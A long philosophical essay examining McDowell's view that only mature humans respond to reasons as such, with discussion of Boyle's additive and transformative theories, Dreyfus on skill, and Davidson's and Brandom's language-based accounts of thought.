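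McDowell is not much interested in prehistory, because he thinks a child's upbringing already shows that reason needs no supernatural source. He concludes that our ignorance of how human culture began gives us no grounds for suspecting a supernatural source there. This seems right as far as it goes, but a child learns from adults who already give and question reasons, and the first creatures to do so had no such adults to learn from. An account of how children develop reason therefore cannot replace an account of how our species evolved it.

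The training that brings a child to understanding is also harder to describe than McDowell's remarks suggest. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if training in correct usage comes before understanding, it is unclear how a creature that doesn't already have a mind could learn from it. Meredith Williams, who defends training, says that a beginner's words count as judgements only as a courtesy from competent speakers. That may describe well how parents talk to babies, but it doesn't explain how the child comes to deserve the courtesy.

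The philosopher Sebastian Rödl argues that training is the wrong model for how parents and infants interact, and he rejects the view that upbringing turns a mere animal into a thinker. Bakhurst accepts the criticism of training but thinks the view needs only revision. He draws on the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Michael Tomasello, who give the child a more active role. On Tomasello's account, children can share attention and goals with a particular partner by around their first birthday. By about three, they are also comfortable with norms and conventions that hold for a whole group, a stage they could not have reached without the earlier one.

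These stages make the transformation easier to understand than Rorty's sudden descent at the age of four, but they also create a difficulty for McDowell. Tomasello thinks that even a one-year-old's ability to share attention and goals is distinctively human. If so, humans differ from apes before they can examine a reason, and perhaps before they can say much. McDowell can still hold that the later ability to examine reasons matters most, but he can no longer treat the infant as an animal like any other, distinguished only by its potential.

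Another objection, made in *Unbounded Naturalism*, an essay on McDowell's debt to German idealism, is that his account of upbringing is slim and leaves little room for critical reflection. A child could presumably absorb everything her elders think and never question it. In his replies in Willaschek's volume, McDowell compares reflection to repairing a ship while it stays afloat, an image he takes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. We test some of our views while relying on others, and so can gradually change the outlook we grew up with. This is a good description of the ability to reflect, but McDowell still has not explained how being taught an outlook gives someone the ability to criticise it.

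### Which creatures meet the condition

If McDowell's claim is transcendental, discoveries about animals can't count against one part of it, but they could count against the rest. Similarly, we can learn from a law book that perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath, without observing any witnesses. But to find out whether a particular witness committed perjury, we need evidence, including evidence about what the witness knew.

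McDowell's claim that other animals do not respond to reasons as such depends on two premises:

1. To respond to a reason as such, a creature must be able to ask whether it is a good enough reason.
2. No animal except a mature human being is able to ask this.

The first premise states a condition, which a philosopher can defend by argument alone. The second is about which creatures meet that condition. We can't infer from the first premise that chimpanzees fail to meet it, just as we can't infer from the definition of perjury that a witness was honest. So even if McDowell's account of the condition is a priori, his conclusion about animals is open to evidence, which is why experiments that test whether chimpanzees weigh evidence are relevant.

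The transcendental reading therefore protects less than Sachs's formula might suggest. It protects McDowell's account of what responding to reasons is from objections based only on how that ability evolved, but not the traditional boundary between human beings and all other animals.

McDowell could try to close this gap by making language part of the condition. The second premise would then be fairly safe, since no other living animal has a language like ours. But he would need to show that nothing done without language could count as questioning a reason. If humans merely happen to acquire this ability through language, another creature might acquire it differently, and the extension would again be a matter for research.

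The condition does not match the human species exactly either. McDowell speaks of mature human beings, and Sachs has to add the word "normal" on his behalf. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, points out that theories like McDowell's require their supporters to say unpalatable things about people whose capacity for rational activity is seriously diminished. Some of these people may not be able to question their reasons. If we exclude them on the evidence of what they can do, we should be prepared to include an animal on the same sort of evidence.

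This distinction already appears in some recent philosophy. In *Practically Rational Animals*, Hegarty (2025) argues that if animals work out new means to their ends for themselves, they are probably self-conscious. He defends this link by philosophical argument, but whether any animal reasons in this way is a separate question that ethologists are better placed to answer.

One can also admit more animals by relaxing the condition. Crary thinks critics misread McDowell when they take him to imply that animals are mindless, but that we can see what is wrong with this charge only if we adopt a more flexible notion of a concept than his. She cites observations of dogs to argue that they have concepts in her sense, and describes them as being at "partial stages of rational development". These observations could be accurate without refuting McDowell, because he uses "concept" for something more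 demanding, and she would need evidence of a dog questioning its reasons to refute him.

Bakhurst uses the same point to reconcile McDowell with Tomasello, who credits apes and infants with intentions of their own. Tomasello means that they can represent a situation without acting on it, try out possible actions in thought and keep track of how likely and how desirable the results are. Bakhurst sees no reason for McDowell to deny any of this, because McDowell requires more for intentional thought, including self-consciousness. This seems reasonable, but an animal that compares possible outcomes before it acts is already some way towards questioning its first inclination, so it may be closer to meeting McDowell's standard than he supposes.

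Each time an animal passes a test, someone can say that it responded to the reason but not to the reason *as such*, so evidence may never be allowed to count against the claim. To avoid this, McDowell's defenders would have to say in advance what behaviour would show that an animal can question a reason. This is difficult because, on McDowell's view, a person can have the ability without using it. But people do sometimes use it, and we recognise when they do. A defender who accepted no behaviour as evidence would make the claim impossible to refute, but would also have no good grounds for saying that chimpanzees lack the ability.

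### Whether the two perspectives can be kept apart

Sachs ends by doubting the division of labour he finds in McDowell. He thinks McDowell describes the manifest image about as well as anyone has. But the scientific image is also meant as an account of what human beings are, and philosophers cannot simply set aside its authority. Sellars saw a clash between the two images and thought philosophers had to reconcile them. McDowell, following Wittgenstein, tends to think the clash will disappear once we stop asking certain questions. Sachs suspects that McDowell has underestimated the problem and that we may have to "do philosophy the hard way", a phrase he adapts from Rorty's praise of Sellars.

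Atytalla (2019) makes a related complaint in *On the Explanatory Limits of Concepts and Causes*. McDowell says he is not offering a theory of mind and wants to free us from the apparent need to ask how thought can be about the world. But he asks us to widen our idea of nature to make room for reason, which at least suggests a theory of nature. Atytalla would rather answer the question. He proposes that norms emerge from biological processes that follow natural laws, and that they can be continuous with those processes while still being a distinctive kind of thing.

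McDowell's reply to Macdonald makes such questions hard for him to avoid. He says he is "quite happy" to suppose that some happenings in nature fall under natural law and that others do not, because freedom is at work in them. This goes beyond saying that scientists and philosophers describe the same events for different purposes. If the woman's decision to run from the bull is free in this sense, then no law of nature covers it, however much a physiologist learns about her nerves and muscles. A scientist who expects laws to cover everything would disagree with McDowell about what happened in the field.

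He admits that free actions cannot simply be independent of the workings of our internal organs, which science can surely explain, and that how the two are related is a good question. An answer would have to discuss both reasons and nerves and connect them. Sachs's formula assigns these subjects to separate inquiries without specifying who should connect them.

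## Whether reason transforms perception and action or is added to them

Suppose McDowell is right that the woman in the field can question her reasons and the dog cannot. She might still see and feel fear as the dog does, and also be able to check what her sight and fear incline her to think and do. Or that ability might make her sight and fear different from the dog's.

The philosopher Matthew Boyle named these two positions. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012, published in a journal in 2016), he calls a theory additive if it explains perceiving and desiring without presupposing any connection to reflection on reasons, and then adds rational thought as an independent capacity. This capacity monitors and regulates what we believe because of our perceptions and what we do because of our desires.

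Boyle prefers a transformative theory, on which being rational changes what perceiving, desiring and acting are. He has described rationality as rational animals' "distinctive manner of having powers", rather than one more power that they have. On his view, a human being's way of perceiving is related to perception in general much as red is related to colour. You can't remove the redness from red paint and leave it merely coloured, because being red is the way in which it is coloured.

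Boyle finds this idea in Aristotle, and the German philosopher Johann Gottfried von Herder wrote in 1772 that human beings differ from animals in kind because all their powers are oriented differently, not because they have an extra power.

An additive theorist can agree with McDowell that the ability to question reasons is a difference in kind, and deny only that this difference extends to everything else the woman does.

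### Boyle's two problems

Boyle argues that additive theories face two difficulties, each resembling a classic problem for Descartes's view that mind and body are distinct substances. Descartes's critics asked how an immaterial mind could move a body. Boyle's *interaction problem* is a similar question about two parts of a mind, namely how reason can work together with perception and desire in the right way if perception and desire are what they are independently of reason.

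Suppose the woman sees the loose bull and therefore believes that it is loose. On an additive theory, her seeing is the same kind of state as the dog's, which leads the dog to run. But her seeing must also give her capacity for reflection something to assess, and it is hard to say what that could be.

If seeing the bull gave her only an urge to believe that it is loose, she could notice the urge and wonder whether to trust it. But an urge to believe something is not a reason to believe it, so, like someone with a hunch, she would have to ask whether such urges are usually right. In fact, when she wonders whether the bull is loose, she looks at the bull again rather than examining her urges.

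If her seeing instead presented the bull *as loose*, she would have something to accept or reject. The additive theorist would then have to explain why a state that is independent of reflection is so well suited to it. Transformative theorists have an easier answer. Ward (2025), speaking on their behalf in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, says that the fact that there is a doughnut on his desk is the sort of thing he can both see and judge. On this view, his perceptions fit his judgements because perceiving already draws on the capacities that he uses in judging.

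Boyle thinks additive theorists face a *unity problem*: they must explain what entitles a rational subject to think "I", rather than "it", of the animal whose perceptions and desires she oversees. The problem is similar, in his view, to explaining how a person differs from a sailor in a ship. Descartes said that he was not lodged in his body in that way, because a sailor only sees damage to the hull, whereas Descartes felt pain when his body was hurt.

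The woman says, "I see that the bull is loose." If an animal did the seeing and a separate overseer did the thinking, the overseer should report instead that the animal has seen a bull. Boyle worries that an additive theory leaves each of us related to our own eyes as a rider is to her horse when it shies at a bull she hasn't noticed. She may learn from the horse that something is there, and she has every reason to care, since she is sitting on the horse. But she can't say "I see the bull" until she sees it herself.

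### Skilled action

Dreyfus argued that reason makes no difference to our perception and action when we are not thinking about what we are doing. If he is right, reason does not change all of our perception and action. He thought McDowell had ignored the skills we share with animals and infants, such as catching a ball. He called these skills the "ground floor" on which the upper storeys of knowledge rest. Ward reasonably classes this as an additive view, although Dreyfus did not use Boyle's term.

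Catching a fly ball shows how little thought a skill may need. A baseball outfielder can get to the right place in time by running so that the ball appears to move through his visual field at a constant rate. He doesn't have to work out where the ball will land from its speed and angle, or know that he is using this method.

Dreyfus added that thinking about a skill can ruin it. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball infielder whose fielding got worse once he began to think about the mechanics of his throws. Dreyfus argued that if Knoblauch's skilled throwing had already involved concepts, reflection would only have made them explicit, leaving his bad throws unexplained. He concluded that reflection must have introduced a different kind of content.

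McDowell had a good reply. He accepted that we cope with most situations without reflecting, but held that in mature human beings this coping is "permeated with mindedness". On his view, Knoblauch could always see that the situation called for a throw to first base. He let this guide him when things went well, and stopped to think about which movements the throw required when they went badly. His experience could have had the same structure both times, because the change was in how he used it. Similarly, someone who thinks about the spelling of every word will read aloud badly, but this doesn't show that she couldn't spell while she was reading well.

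Knoblauch's trouble is therefore compatible with both views. Some philosophers of sport and music have argued that Dreyfus exaggerated how thoughtless experts are. Even if they are right, the trouble still fits both views, because everyone agrees that reflection sometimes disrupts a skill.

Ward illustrates McDowell's positive claim by imagining that he and a dog called Nelly both leap to catch a frisbee. Neither reflects, but Ward could consider why the frisbee's position made it a good idea to move as he did, and Nelly probably couldn't. Transformative theorists conclude that the ability to catch a frisbee takes a different form in Ward, even if the two leaps look alike and he never thinks about his.

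To explain how an unused ability could make this difference, Ward says that a rational animal's experience is potential "food for thought". Something only has to be edible to count as food, even if nobody eats it.

This comparison helps the additive theorist more than it helps Ward. The same hay is food for a horse but not for a person. Similarly, Ward and Nelly might have the same kind of experience of the frisbee, and his is food for thought only because he can think. The transformative theorist needs to show that an experience we can reflect on must differ *in itself* from one that a dog has.

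Ward tries to show this by examining the alternative. He thinks his opponents must hold that skilled experience has a structure that reflection cannot use. It would then be very hard to see how such experience could justify a belief, and Dreyfus admitted that he owed an account of how what he called the nonconceptual given "is converted" into something that can justify one. The view would also undermine Dreyfus's reliance on phenomenology, the careful description of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. If thought had no access to the experience of skilled action, Dreyfus could not have known that his descriptions of it were accurate.

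These are strong objections to Dreyfus, but other additive theorists can avoid them. They can say that anyone able to reflect can reflect on the experience of leaping for a frisbee, and that it is the same kind of experience as Nelly's.

### Whether a dog sees in our sense

The transformative view can seem unfair to other animals. *The intimate harmony between the intellect and sensibility* (2026) suggests that this is partly because "rational" is a term of praise. When McDowell calls our perception rational, he can sound as if he is calling us more special than other animals.

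A more serious worry is that on this view animals may not perceive at all. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a paper whose title reverses Boyle's, begins by distinguishing two dimensions of the rational use of perception. One is epistemic and the other is reflective. The woman's eyesight lets her know that the bull is loose, for example, and she can also ask whether to trust her eyes in poor light. The paper argues that transformative theorists fail to keep these apart. It then argues as follows:

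1. Unless non-rational animals perceive in exactly our sense of the word, they do not perceive at all.
2. At least some non-rational animals do perceive.
3. So they perceive in precisely our sense, and the transformative theory is false.

Few people would deny that dogs can see, so Boyle has to reject the first premise. He can say that perceiving takes different forms in different animals, just as being coloured takes different forms in a red door and a blue door. The dog and the woman could then both be perceivers.

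This reply answers the argument as stated but leaves an additive theory possible. We can explain what colour is without mentioning red. If perceiving is something dogs and people both do, we should also be able to explain what it is without mentioning reflection, and an additive theory starts from such an explanation. Boyle can answer that the explanation would be abstract and would not describe a separate part of the woman, just as the door has no layer of plain colour underneath its red.

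That is fair, but much depends on what the abstract explanation includes. McDowell allows that an animal aware of a predator has knowledge. If so, gaining knowledge of one's surroundings is something dogs and people have in common. The woman's ability to reflect then adds something to her knowledge, but it isn't needed to explain how she gains knowledge by seeing. The argument doesn't refute Boyle, but its distinction between the epistemic and the reflective therefore weakens the case for thinking that perception must change in kind.

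McLear (2022), in *Rationality*, makes it easier to see what sort of change is in dispute. He is interested in whether Kant held a transformative theory, as several recent interpreters claim, and he finds three commitments in the view that Boyle and Herder share:

- **No addition.** Rational capacities are not simply added to an independent stock of non-rational ones.
- **Individuation.** A rational animal's senses, desires and feelings are either rational themselves or depend on its rational capacities for being the capacities they are.
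- **Actualisation.** Having reason affects the conditions in which those other capacities operate, and what content they have when they do.

Individuation implies the other two commitments, but McLear argues that one can accept those two without it. He calls the view that accepts all three commitments essentialist, and defends a more moderate view, which he attributes to Kant. On this view, reason affects a person's mental life through her rational control of her attention.

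Suppose the woman wonders whether the bull is tied up and looks for a chain. Her question affects where she looks and so what she sees. In that sense reason has affected her perception, though her eyesight may be the same capacity as the dog's. An essentialist has to say that even her most casual glance at the bull exercises a different capacity from the dog's. James Conant, whom McLear quotes, holds that a rational animal's capacity to sense has an "utterly distinct" form, and he allows that this could be true even if its sense organs were physiologically indistinguishable from another animal's.

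The moderate view explains much of the transformative theory's appeal, and it lets us say that the dog and the woman both see the bull in the same sense of "see". Essentialists will reply that it underestimates how deeply reason affects us. *A Plea for Transformative Rationality in Kant* answers McLear partly by arguing that a conflict between motives presupposes a radical transformation of their sensory causes. The woman's fear may compete with her thought that she ought to stay with the child. A cramp could also affect whether she runs, but it wouldn't compete with anything, because it isn't a motive. So perhaps her fear can be weighed against her duty only because reason has already made it into something that can count for or against an action.

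This may be true of a conflict between fear and duty. But a hungry dog can hesitate when a stranger stands next to its bowl, and its hunger and fear seem to conflict without involving reason. Motives can therefore conflict in an animal that cannot weigh them as reasons, and it is not obvious that the woman's fear has to be a different kind of state for her to weigh it.

### How far the transformation reaches

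If reason transforms some of our animal capacities, we might ask whether it transforms all of them. Transformative theorists typically think that natural science cannot completely explain rational capacities, because rational states of mind justify one another and science does not explain things in terms of justification. On their view, the more capacities reason transforms, the fewer science can fully explain.

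Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, argues that this extends rationality too far. Some transformative theorists count a capacity as rational if we can ask "Why?" about some exercises of it, meaning "What are the person's reasons?" We can ask the woman why she believes that the bull is loose, but we can also ask why she is walking over to the gate or deliberately holding her breath. By this test walking and breathing are rational capacities too, so physiology could never completely explain them. That would be surprising, and Hegarty thinks there is a danger that rationality will be extended even further, to processes inside the body that are not things a person does at all.

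The obvious remedy is to limit which capacities reason transforms, but Hegarty argues that the promising ways of doing this are either circular or in conflict with the theory's core commitments.

Such proposals could exclude too much or be circular. If a transformative theorist said that breathing is rational only when someone does it deliberately, then by the same reasoning catching a frisbee would be rational only when the catcher thinks about it. But McDowell's reply to Dreyfus was that reason is present in the unreflective catch as well. If the theorist said instead that reason transforms only the capacities suited to it, she would need a way to identify those capacities other than by calling them the rational ones.

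She might do better to distinguish between an action and the mechanism that makes it possible. The woman can say why she walked to the gate, and a physiologist can explain how her legs kept her upright. Similarly, the outfielder can say that he ran left because the ball was coming down there, but he may have no idea that he was keeping its apparent motion constant. Reason could therefore be involved in his running even if it isn't involved in the method he uses to reach the ball.

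This distinction avoids implying that the muscles themselves are rational, but it also gives the additive theorist an argument. If the woman walks for a reason using a gait that reason does not change, she might likewise judge for a reason using eyesight that reason does not change. The transformative theorist would have to explain why seeing belongs with the action rather than the mechanism. The theorist can reply that seeing the bull gives the woman a reason, whereas the workings of her knees do not. But this reply raises the interaction problem again, along with the question of whether a perception must itself be rational to supply a reason.

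### A science of the transformation

Ward believes that scientists can study how reason transforms us, and that embodied cognitive scientists should adopt the transformative view. Embodied cognitive science explains mental abilities by how an organism's body interacts with its surroundings. It developed in opposition to cognitivism, which explains those abilities by rule-governed operations on symbols inside the head. Adapting a remark by the philosopher Andy Clark, Ward says that cognitivism is a good model of systems that are good at logic and bad at frisbee. Embodied cognitive science has the opposite problem, since it gives a good account of how we catch a frisbee but a poor one of how we reason.

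Its practitioners tend to begin with simple skills and work upwards, and Ward thinks this draws them towards additive views. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, for example, believe that people keep a basic form of perception without content alongside the reasoning capacities they acquire from their culture. They discuss a picture of black and white blobs in which one can suddenly see a Dalmatian. They say that someone with the right upbringing will be irresistibly tempted to judge that it is a dog, and that her history of interactions explains why the perception and the judgement go together.

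Ward objects that this explains why someone is tempted to make the judgement, not what reason they have to make it. He is right, because people are also tempted to believe what they would like to be true. Hutto and Myin have described how the perception might cause the judgement, but not how the perception could support it.

A researcher could avoid the interaction problem by denying that reasoning differs in kind from skills like catching. Ward calls this view deflationist and tentatively attributes it to the philosopher Shaun Gallagher. On this view, doing arithmetic might be largely a matter of skilfully moving the beads on an abacus.

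Ward replies that moving beads shows an understanding of mathematics only if the person moving them grasps what counts as a good reason in mathematics and could revise her view of it. Without that, he says, a mathematician's response to an unfinished proof would be no different in kind from a moth's response to a lightbulb. But the comparison with a moth makes the deflationist's position look worse than it is, because many animals fall between moths and mathematicians, and a deflationist could hold that they grasp reasons to varying degrees.

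Ward proposes that researchers start from human culture. He takes this from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who argued that culture allows us to communicate and negotiate meanings. Children who play frisbee together also learn to argue about whether a catch was fair, and on Ward's view this changes what a catch is for them. He also draws on the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who holds that infants begin with a "starter kit" of emotional and attentional dispositions and general-purpose learning, and develop new kinds of thinking by growing up among people who already think in those ways. Work of this kind could supply much of the detail missing from McDowell's remarks about second nature.

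It is less clear that it supports the transformative view over its rivals. An additive theorist also needs to explain where the capacity for reflection comes from, and she could use Heyes's account to do so. Culture does change how we perceive, since a literate adult can hardly look at a street sign in her own language and see only shapes. But she may be using the same eyesight she had before she could read, so this is evidence for McLear's moderate view and not for the essentialist one. Ward concedes that rationality need not *wholly* transform human minds, and he applies the claim only to some of our skills, which brings him closer to the moderate view than his criticism of additive theories suggests.

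### What an additive theorist can answer

The unity problem is the easier of Boyle's problems to answer. An additive theorist can say that "I" refers to the whole animal. The woman is one animal that both sees the bull and thinks about it, whereas the rider and her horse are two. We already use "I" for things reason does not control, as in "I sneezed".

Boyle could reply that seeing is more intimately ours than sneezing, because the woman doesn't merely observe her own eyesight. When she sees the bull, she normally takes it to be loose without first checking what her eyes are doing. But additive theorists can accept this too. They think reflection is a separate capacity, but they don't have to think it belongs to a separate person who watches the animal from inside.

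Her answer to the interaction problem depends on what she thinks perception is. If it is only an impulse, or has no content, she has no good answer, which is the problem for Dreyfus and for Hutto and Myin. But she can say that perception presents things as being a certain way to dogs and people alike. A dog that takes a friendly calf for a dangerous animal has made a mistake, even though it can't reflect on it. If the woman makes the same mistake, her perception gives her something she can accept or question without having to convert it first.

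McDowell would object that only conceptual content can justify a belief, but that premise is hard to keep once he allows that a dog's perception can give it a reason to run. Additive theorists still have to explain how reflection uses what perception presents, and transformative theorists, who say that human perception is already fit for judgement, have to explain how it became so.

McDowell could therefore give up the essentialist version of the transformative view and keep his difference in kind, since the woman would still be able to question her reasons and the dog would not. He would lose the claim that this difference extends to every glance and every leap for a frisbee. That claim would make human beings much more unlike other animals than the ability to step back does on its own. When the woman and the dog both see the bull and are afraid, neither the seeing nor the fear would be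 quite the same kind of state in both. The claim would also leave us unsure what to say about a machine with no animal senses for reason to transform. Boyle's problems do not force us to accept the claim, since an additive theorist can answer the unity problem and, if she grants that animal perception has content, most of the interaction problem.

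## The view that language and social commitment make the difference

McDowell thinks language makes it possible to question a reason, but he has not shown that only language could. Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom each tied thought more closely to language, arguing that a creature can think only if it communicates with other speakers. If either is right, the dog in the field is outside the space of reasons, however cleverly it behaves, because it can't talk to anyone.

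### Davidson's argument from belief to language

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson counts a creature as rational if it has propositional attitudes, such as the belief that it is raining or the hope that it will stop, even if its beliefs are foolish.

He begins with a dog described by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. The dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog paws at the oak and barks into its branches. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog believe that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby? A person could believe one of these things without the other, but it is hard to know what the question means for a dog. And anyone who believes that something is a tree must also believe many other things about trees, such as that they grow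 and need water, and we have no idea how to find out whether a dog believes these things.

Davidson admits that these doubts suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language. His main argument goes further:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief understands that a belief can be mistaken, and so has the idea of a truth independent of what it believes.
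4. A creature can get that idea only by communicating with others in a language.
5. So only creatures with a language have propositional attitudes.

He supports step 2 with an example about surprise. In it, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, and not merely startled, he has to notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, which is a belief about a belief. He thinks that having any beliefs at all requires a stock of them, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

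For step 4 he offers an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. To work out the distance, he would have to look from a second place. In the same way, he thinks, a creature gets the idea of an objective world when it and another creature respond to the same object and language connects them. He calls this triangulation.

One obvious objection is that explaining what dogs do by their beliefs and desires works. Davidson replies that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one by saying that it wanted to destroy an airplane, and that this might be the best explanation available to him but would still be wrong. The example shows that a useful explanation can be false. But we reject that explanation of the missile because we know that people who wanted to destroy airplanes built it, and nobody has a better explanation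 of that kind for the dog.

Couto (2022) reads Davidson as making a weaker claim, that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. If a dog, Fido, wags his tail when his owner comes home, we can usefully say that he believes his owner is home. But if his owner is the president of the United States, we cannot tell from anything Fido does whether he believes that the president is home. On this reading, Davidson is a sceptic about animal thought but does not deny it. That makes his conclusion easier to accept, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that a creature "cannot have a thought unless it has language".

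### The steps that critics reject

Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that either step 2 or step 4 fails, depending on what "the concept of belief" means. It might mean what psychologists test when they ask whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief. Many of them think that children pass such tests only at about the age of four. If they are right, step 2 is false, because children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. Other psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language, and step 4 fails instead.

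Davidson probably meant something less demanding, an understanding that the world may not be as one takes it to be. He treats surprise as the sign of this understanding, and Roskies points out that infants seem capable of surprise. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, infants as young as five months watched one toy and then a second go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

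This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't settle whether the infant is surprised or, in Davidson's distinction, only startled. Her longer look suggests that she expected two toys, but it doesn't show that she noticed her expectation was wrong. The same distinction also raises a problem for Davidson. If an infant can expect two toys, see one and from then on expect one, she has changed her mind without thinking about her own mind. Davidson needs to explain why that isn't enough for belief, but he mostly just asserts this.

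Davidson concedes that step 4 is incomplete. He claims that we can get the idea of objective truth only through communication, but writes "I do not know how to show this", and adds that he has no idea how else we could get it. Roskies sees no reason why triangulation would need words. Suppose a second dog sees the cat go up the maple and barks there, and the first dog runs over to join it. Two creatures have responded to the same cat, and one has corrected the other. Davidson could reply that the first dog only changed its behaviour. But then he needs to explain what a spoken correction adds, which is what triangulation was supposed to explain.

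She also objects that another creature can't help me discover an external world unless I already take that creature to be part of it. Davidson's own example raises a similar doubt, because he finds out that his pocket is empty by putting his hand in it, without anyone telling him. It isn't clear why a creature that had never talked to anyone couldn't learn from many such disappointments that it is sometimes wrong.

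### The parrot and the thermometer

Brandom also thinks that only creatures with language think in the full sense, but he starts from what people do when they make claims. He often introduces his view with a question that Wanderer quotes in *Parrots*: what is the difference between a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things and a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances?

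A parrot that says "red" when it sees red things may be just as accurate as a person. But the person knows what calling something red commits her to. She can conclude that it is coloured, she knows that she can't also call it green, and she may take back what she said if someone tells her that there is a red lamp overhead. The parrot responds reliably but does none of this. The same is true of Sellars's thermometer, which can register 35 degrees but can't conclude that it is a hot day.

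Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes making a claim as exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible. A speaker takes on a commitment, which is whatever the claim makes her answerable for. She may or may not have an entitlement, which is the right to make the claim, and others can always ask whether she has it. To understand her is to know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what it rules out. Brandom follows Sellars in calling this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons.

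### A conversation about rain

Ruth and Tom are about to paint a fence, and Ruth says that it will rain this afternoon. This commits her to that claim and to what follows from it, including that the fence will get wet. She can't consistently add that the afternoon will be dry. Tom has no reason to doubt her, so he treats her as entitled to her claim, which lets him use it himself. He could repeat it to a neighbour, and refer the neighbour to Ruth if questioned.

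Instead, Tom asks Ruth how she knows. His question doesn't commit him to anything about the weather. Ruth is still committed to her claim about rain, but she now owes him a reason. She says that the newspaper predicted it, which is a second claim she may also have to defend. If the newspaper did predict rain and its forecasts are usually right, she is entitled to both claims and Tom can rely on her word again.

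Then Tom notices that the newspaper is yesterday's. He commits himself to the claim that the forecast is a day old, and he can prove it by showing her the date. Ruth is no longer entitled to say that it will rain today, but she is still committed to that claim until she takes it back. Tom is not now entitled to say that it will stay dry, because an old forecast of rain is not evidence of dry weather. Once Ruth takes back her claim, neither of them is committed to anything about the afternoon's weather.

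Ruth and Tom keep track of all this separately, and they can disagree. If Tom had misread the date, he would have treated Ruth as having lost an entitlement she still had.

A barometer pointing to "Rain" would have given Ruth a good reason for her claim. If the barometer was faulty, someone would have to repair it, but there would be no claim to take back, because a barometer doesn't make claims.

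Brandom compares commitment to obligation, and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this can't be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion. Ruth's claim has endless consequences, and she is surely not obliged to state them all, or even to think of them. Brandom still needs a norm that applies to Ruth but not to the barometer, though he may be able to find one in entitlement. If Tom had shown Ruth the date and she still insisted that it would rain, she would be doing something wrong, whether or not we call her commitment an obligation.

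### Brandom and McDowell on experience

Suppose Ruth looks out of the window and sees that it is raining. For McDowell, her experience presents the rain to her and so gives her a reason to believe that it is raining. Brandom, in *Perception and Rational Constraint*, thinks that experience isn't needed for this. On his view, if Ruth has the right nervous system and training, she simply comes to judge that it is raining when she faces a wet garden. Something in her eyes and nerves causes the judgement, and so explains it, but doesn't justify it. She isn't aware of this cause, and it has no conceptual content.

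The justification for a belief can come from someone other than the believer. If Tom knows that Ruth is good at telling when it is raining, he can infer that it is raining from the fact that she believes it is, even if she couldn't say why anyone should trust her observations. Brandom insists that Tom's reasoning belongs to the space of reasons. He agrees with McDowell that the world must constrain our thinking rationally, and not just cause it. But he says McDowell slides from constraint by the facts to constraint by *experience* of the facts. He blames this on McDowell's individualist assumption that whoever makes a judgement must also be able to say what justifies it.

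Brandom is right that McDowell needs an argument for this assumption. But his own account leaves out what Ruth herself has to go on. Suppose that in a cellar she sometimes gets a feeling that it is raining, and is nearly always right. Tom can rely on her there as much as he can when she is at the window. But Ruth herself has something to go on only at the window, where she can look again and see the drops on the glass. Brandom could reply that at the window she can make further judgements, for example about the drops, and offer those as her reasons. This is true, but it seems to get the order of explanation wrong, since she can make those judgements only because she sees the rain.

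Brandom and McDowell also disagree about Sellars. Brandom wrote that one of the major tasks of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* is to dismantle empiricism. McDowell says this is quite wrong in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*.

The disagreement affects what McDowell and Brandom can say about animals. McDowell allows that a cat knows its prey is there, though it can't examine its grounds. On Brandom's account, a person watching the cat stare at a hole in the wall has a reason to believe a mouse is behind it, but the cat has made no claim for that reason to justify. Because Brandom explains sapience without mentioning sensation, his account also leaves open whether a computer that feels nothing could be sapient.

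### Whether thinkers need recognition

A person can think even if others don't recognise her as someone who makes claims. Thought may seem to depend on such recognition if commitments belong to a practice in which people hold one another to what they say. But imagine a servant in a society whose courts refuse to hear servants and whose masters never ask them for a reason. It would be absurd to conclude that she doesn't think because nobody officially treats her as someone who makes claims.

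Brandom has several good replies. People can be wrong about who is entitled to what. If everyone in Ruth's street had taken yesterday's newspaper for today's, they would all have mistakenly treated her as entitled to her claim. He can add that the masters treat the servant as answerable whenever they blame her for misunderstanding an order, whatever they say about servants. And a person who has already learned to give reasons doesn't stop thinking if she is stranded on an island, because she can challenge her own claims.

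But these replies change the view. If the masters are wrong about the servant, something about her must make them wrong, presumably her ability to defend what she says and take it back when she has to. She would have that ability even if nobody ever acknowledged it. She probably needed other people to acquire it, but McDowell thinks that too.

It is also unclear how the practice could have started. If nobody can think until others attribute commitments to them, and attributing a commitment is already a kind of thinking, then nobody could have been the first to think. Brandom can answer that the practice could have developed gradually, as the use of money could have. In his 2018 lectures, he treats the ability to tell what follows from what as a kind of know-how that people can later put into words using terms such as "if", so people could have corrected one another before they could think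 about commitments as such.

### Reasoning without words

The philosopher Donald Weiss invented a case that tests both Davidson's view and Brandom's, and Davidson quotes it at length. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth. He has no language and has never met another creature, though people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it into shape but can't. He tries again more methodically and fails again. He paces about, then sits down and stares ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it into shape.

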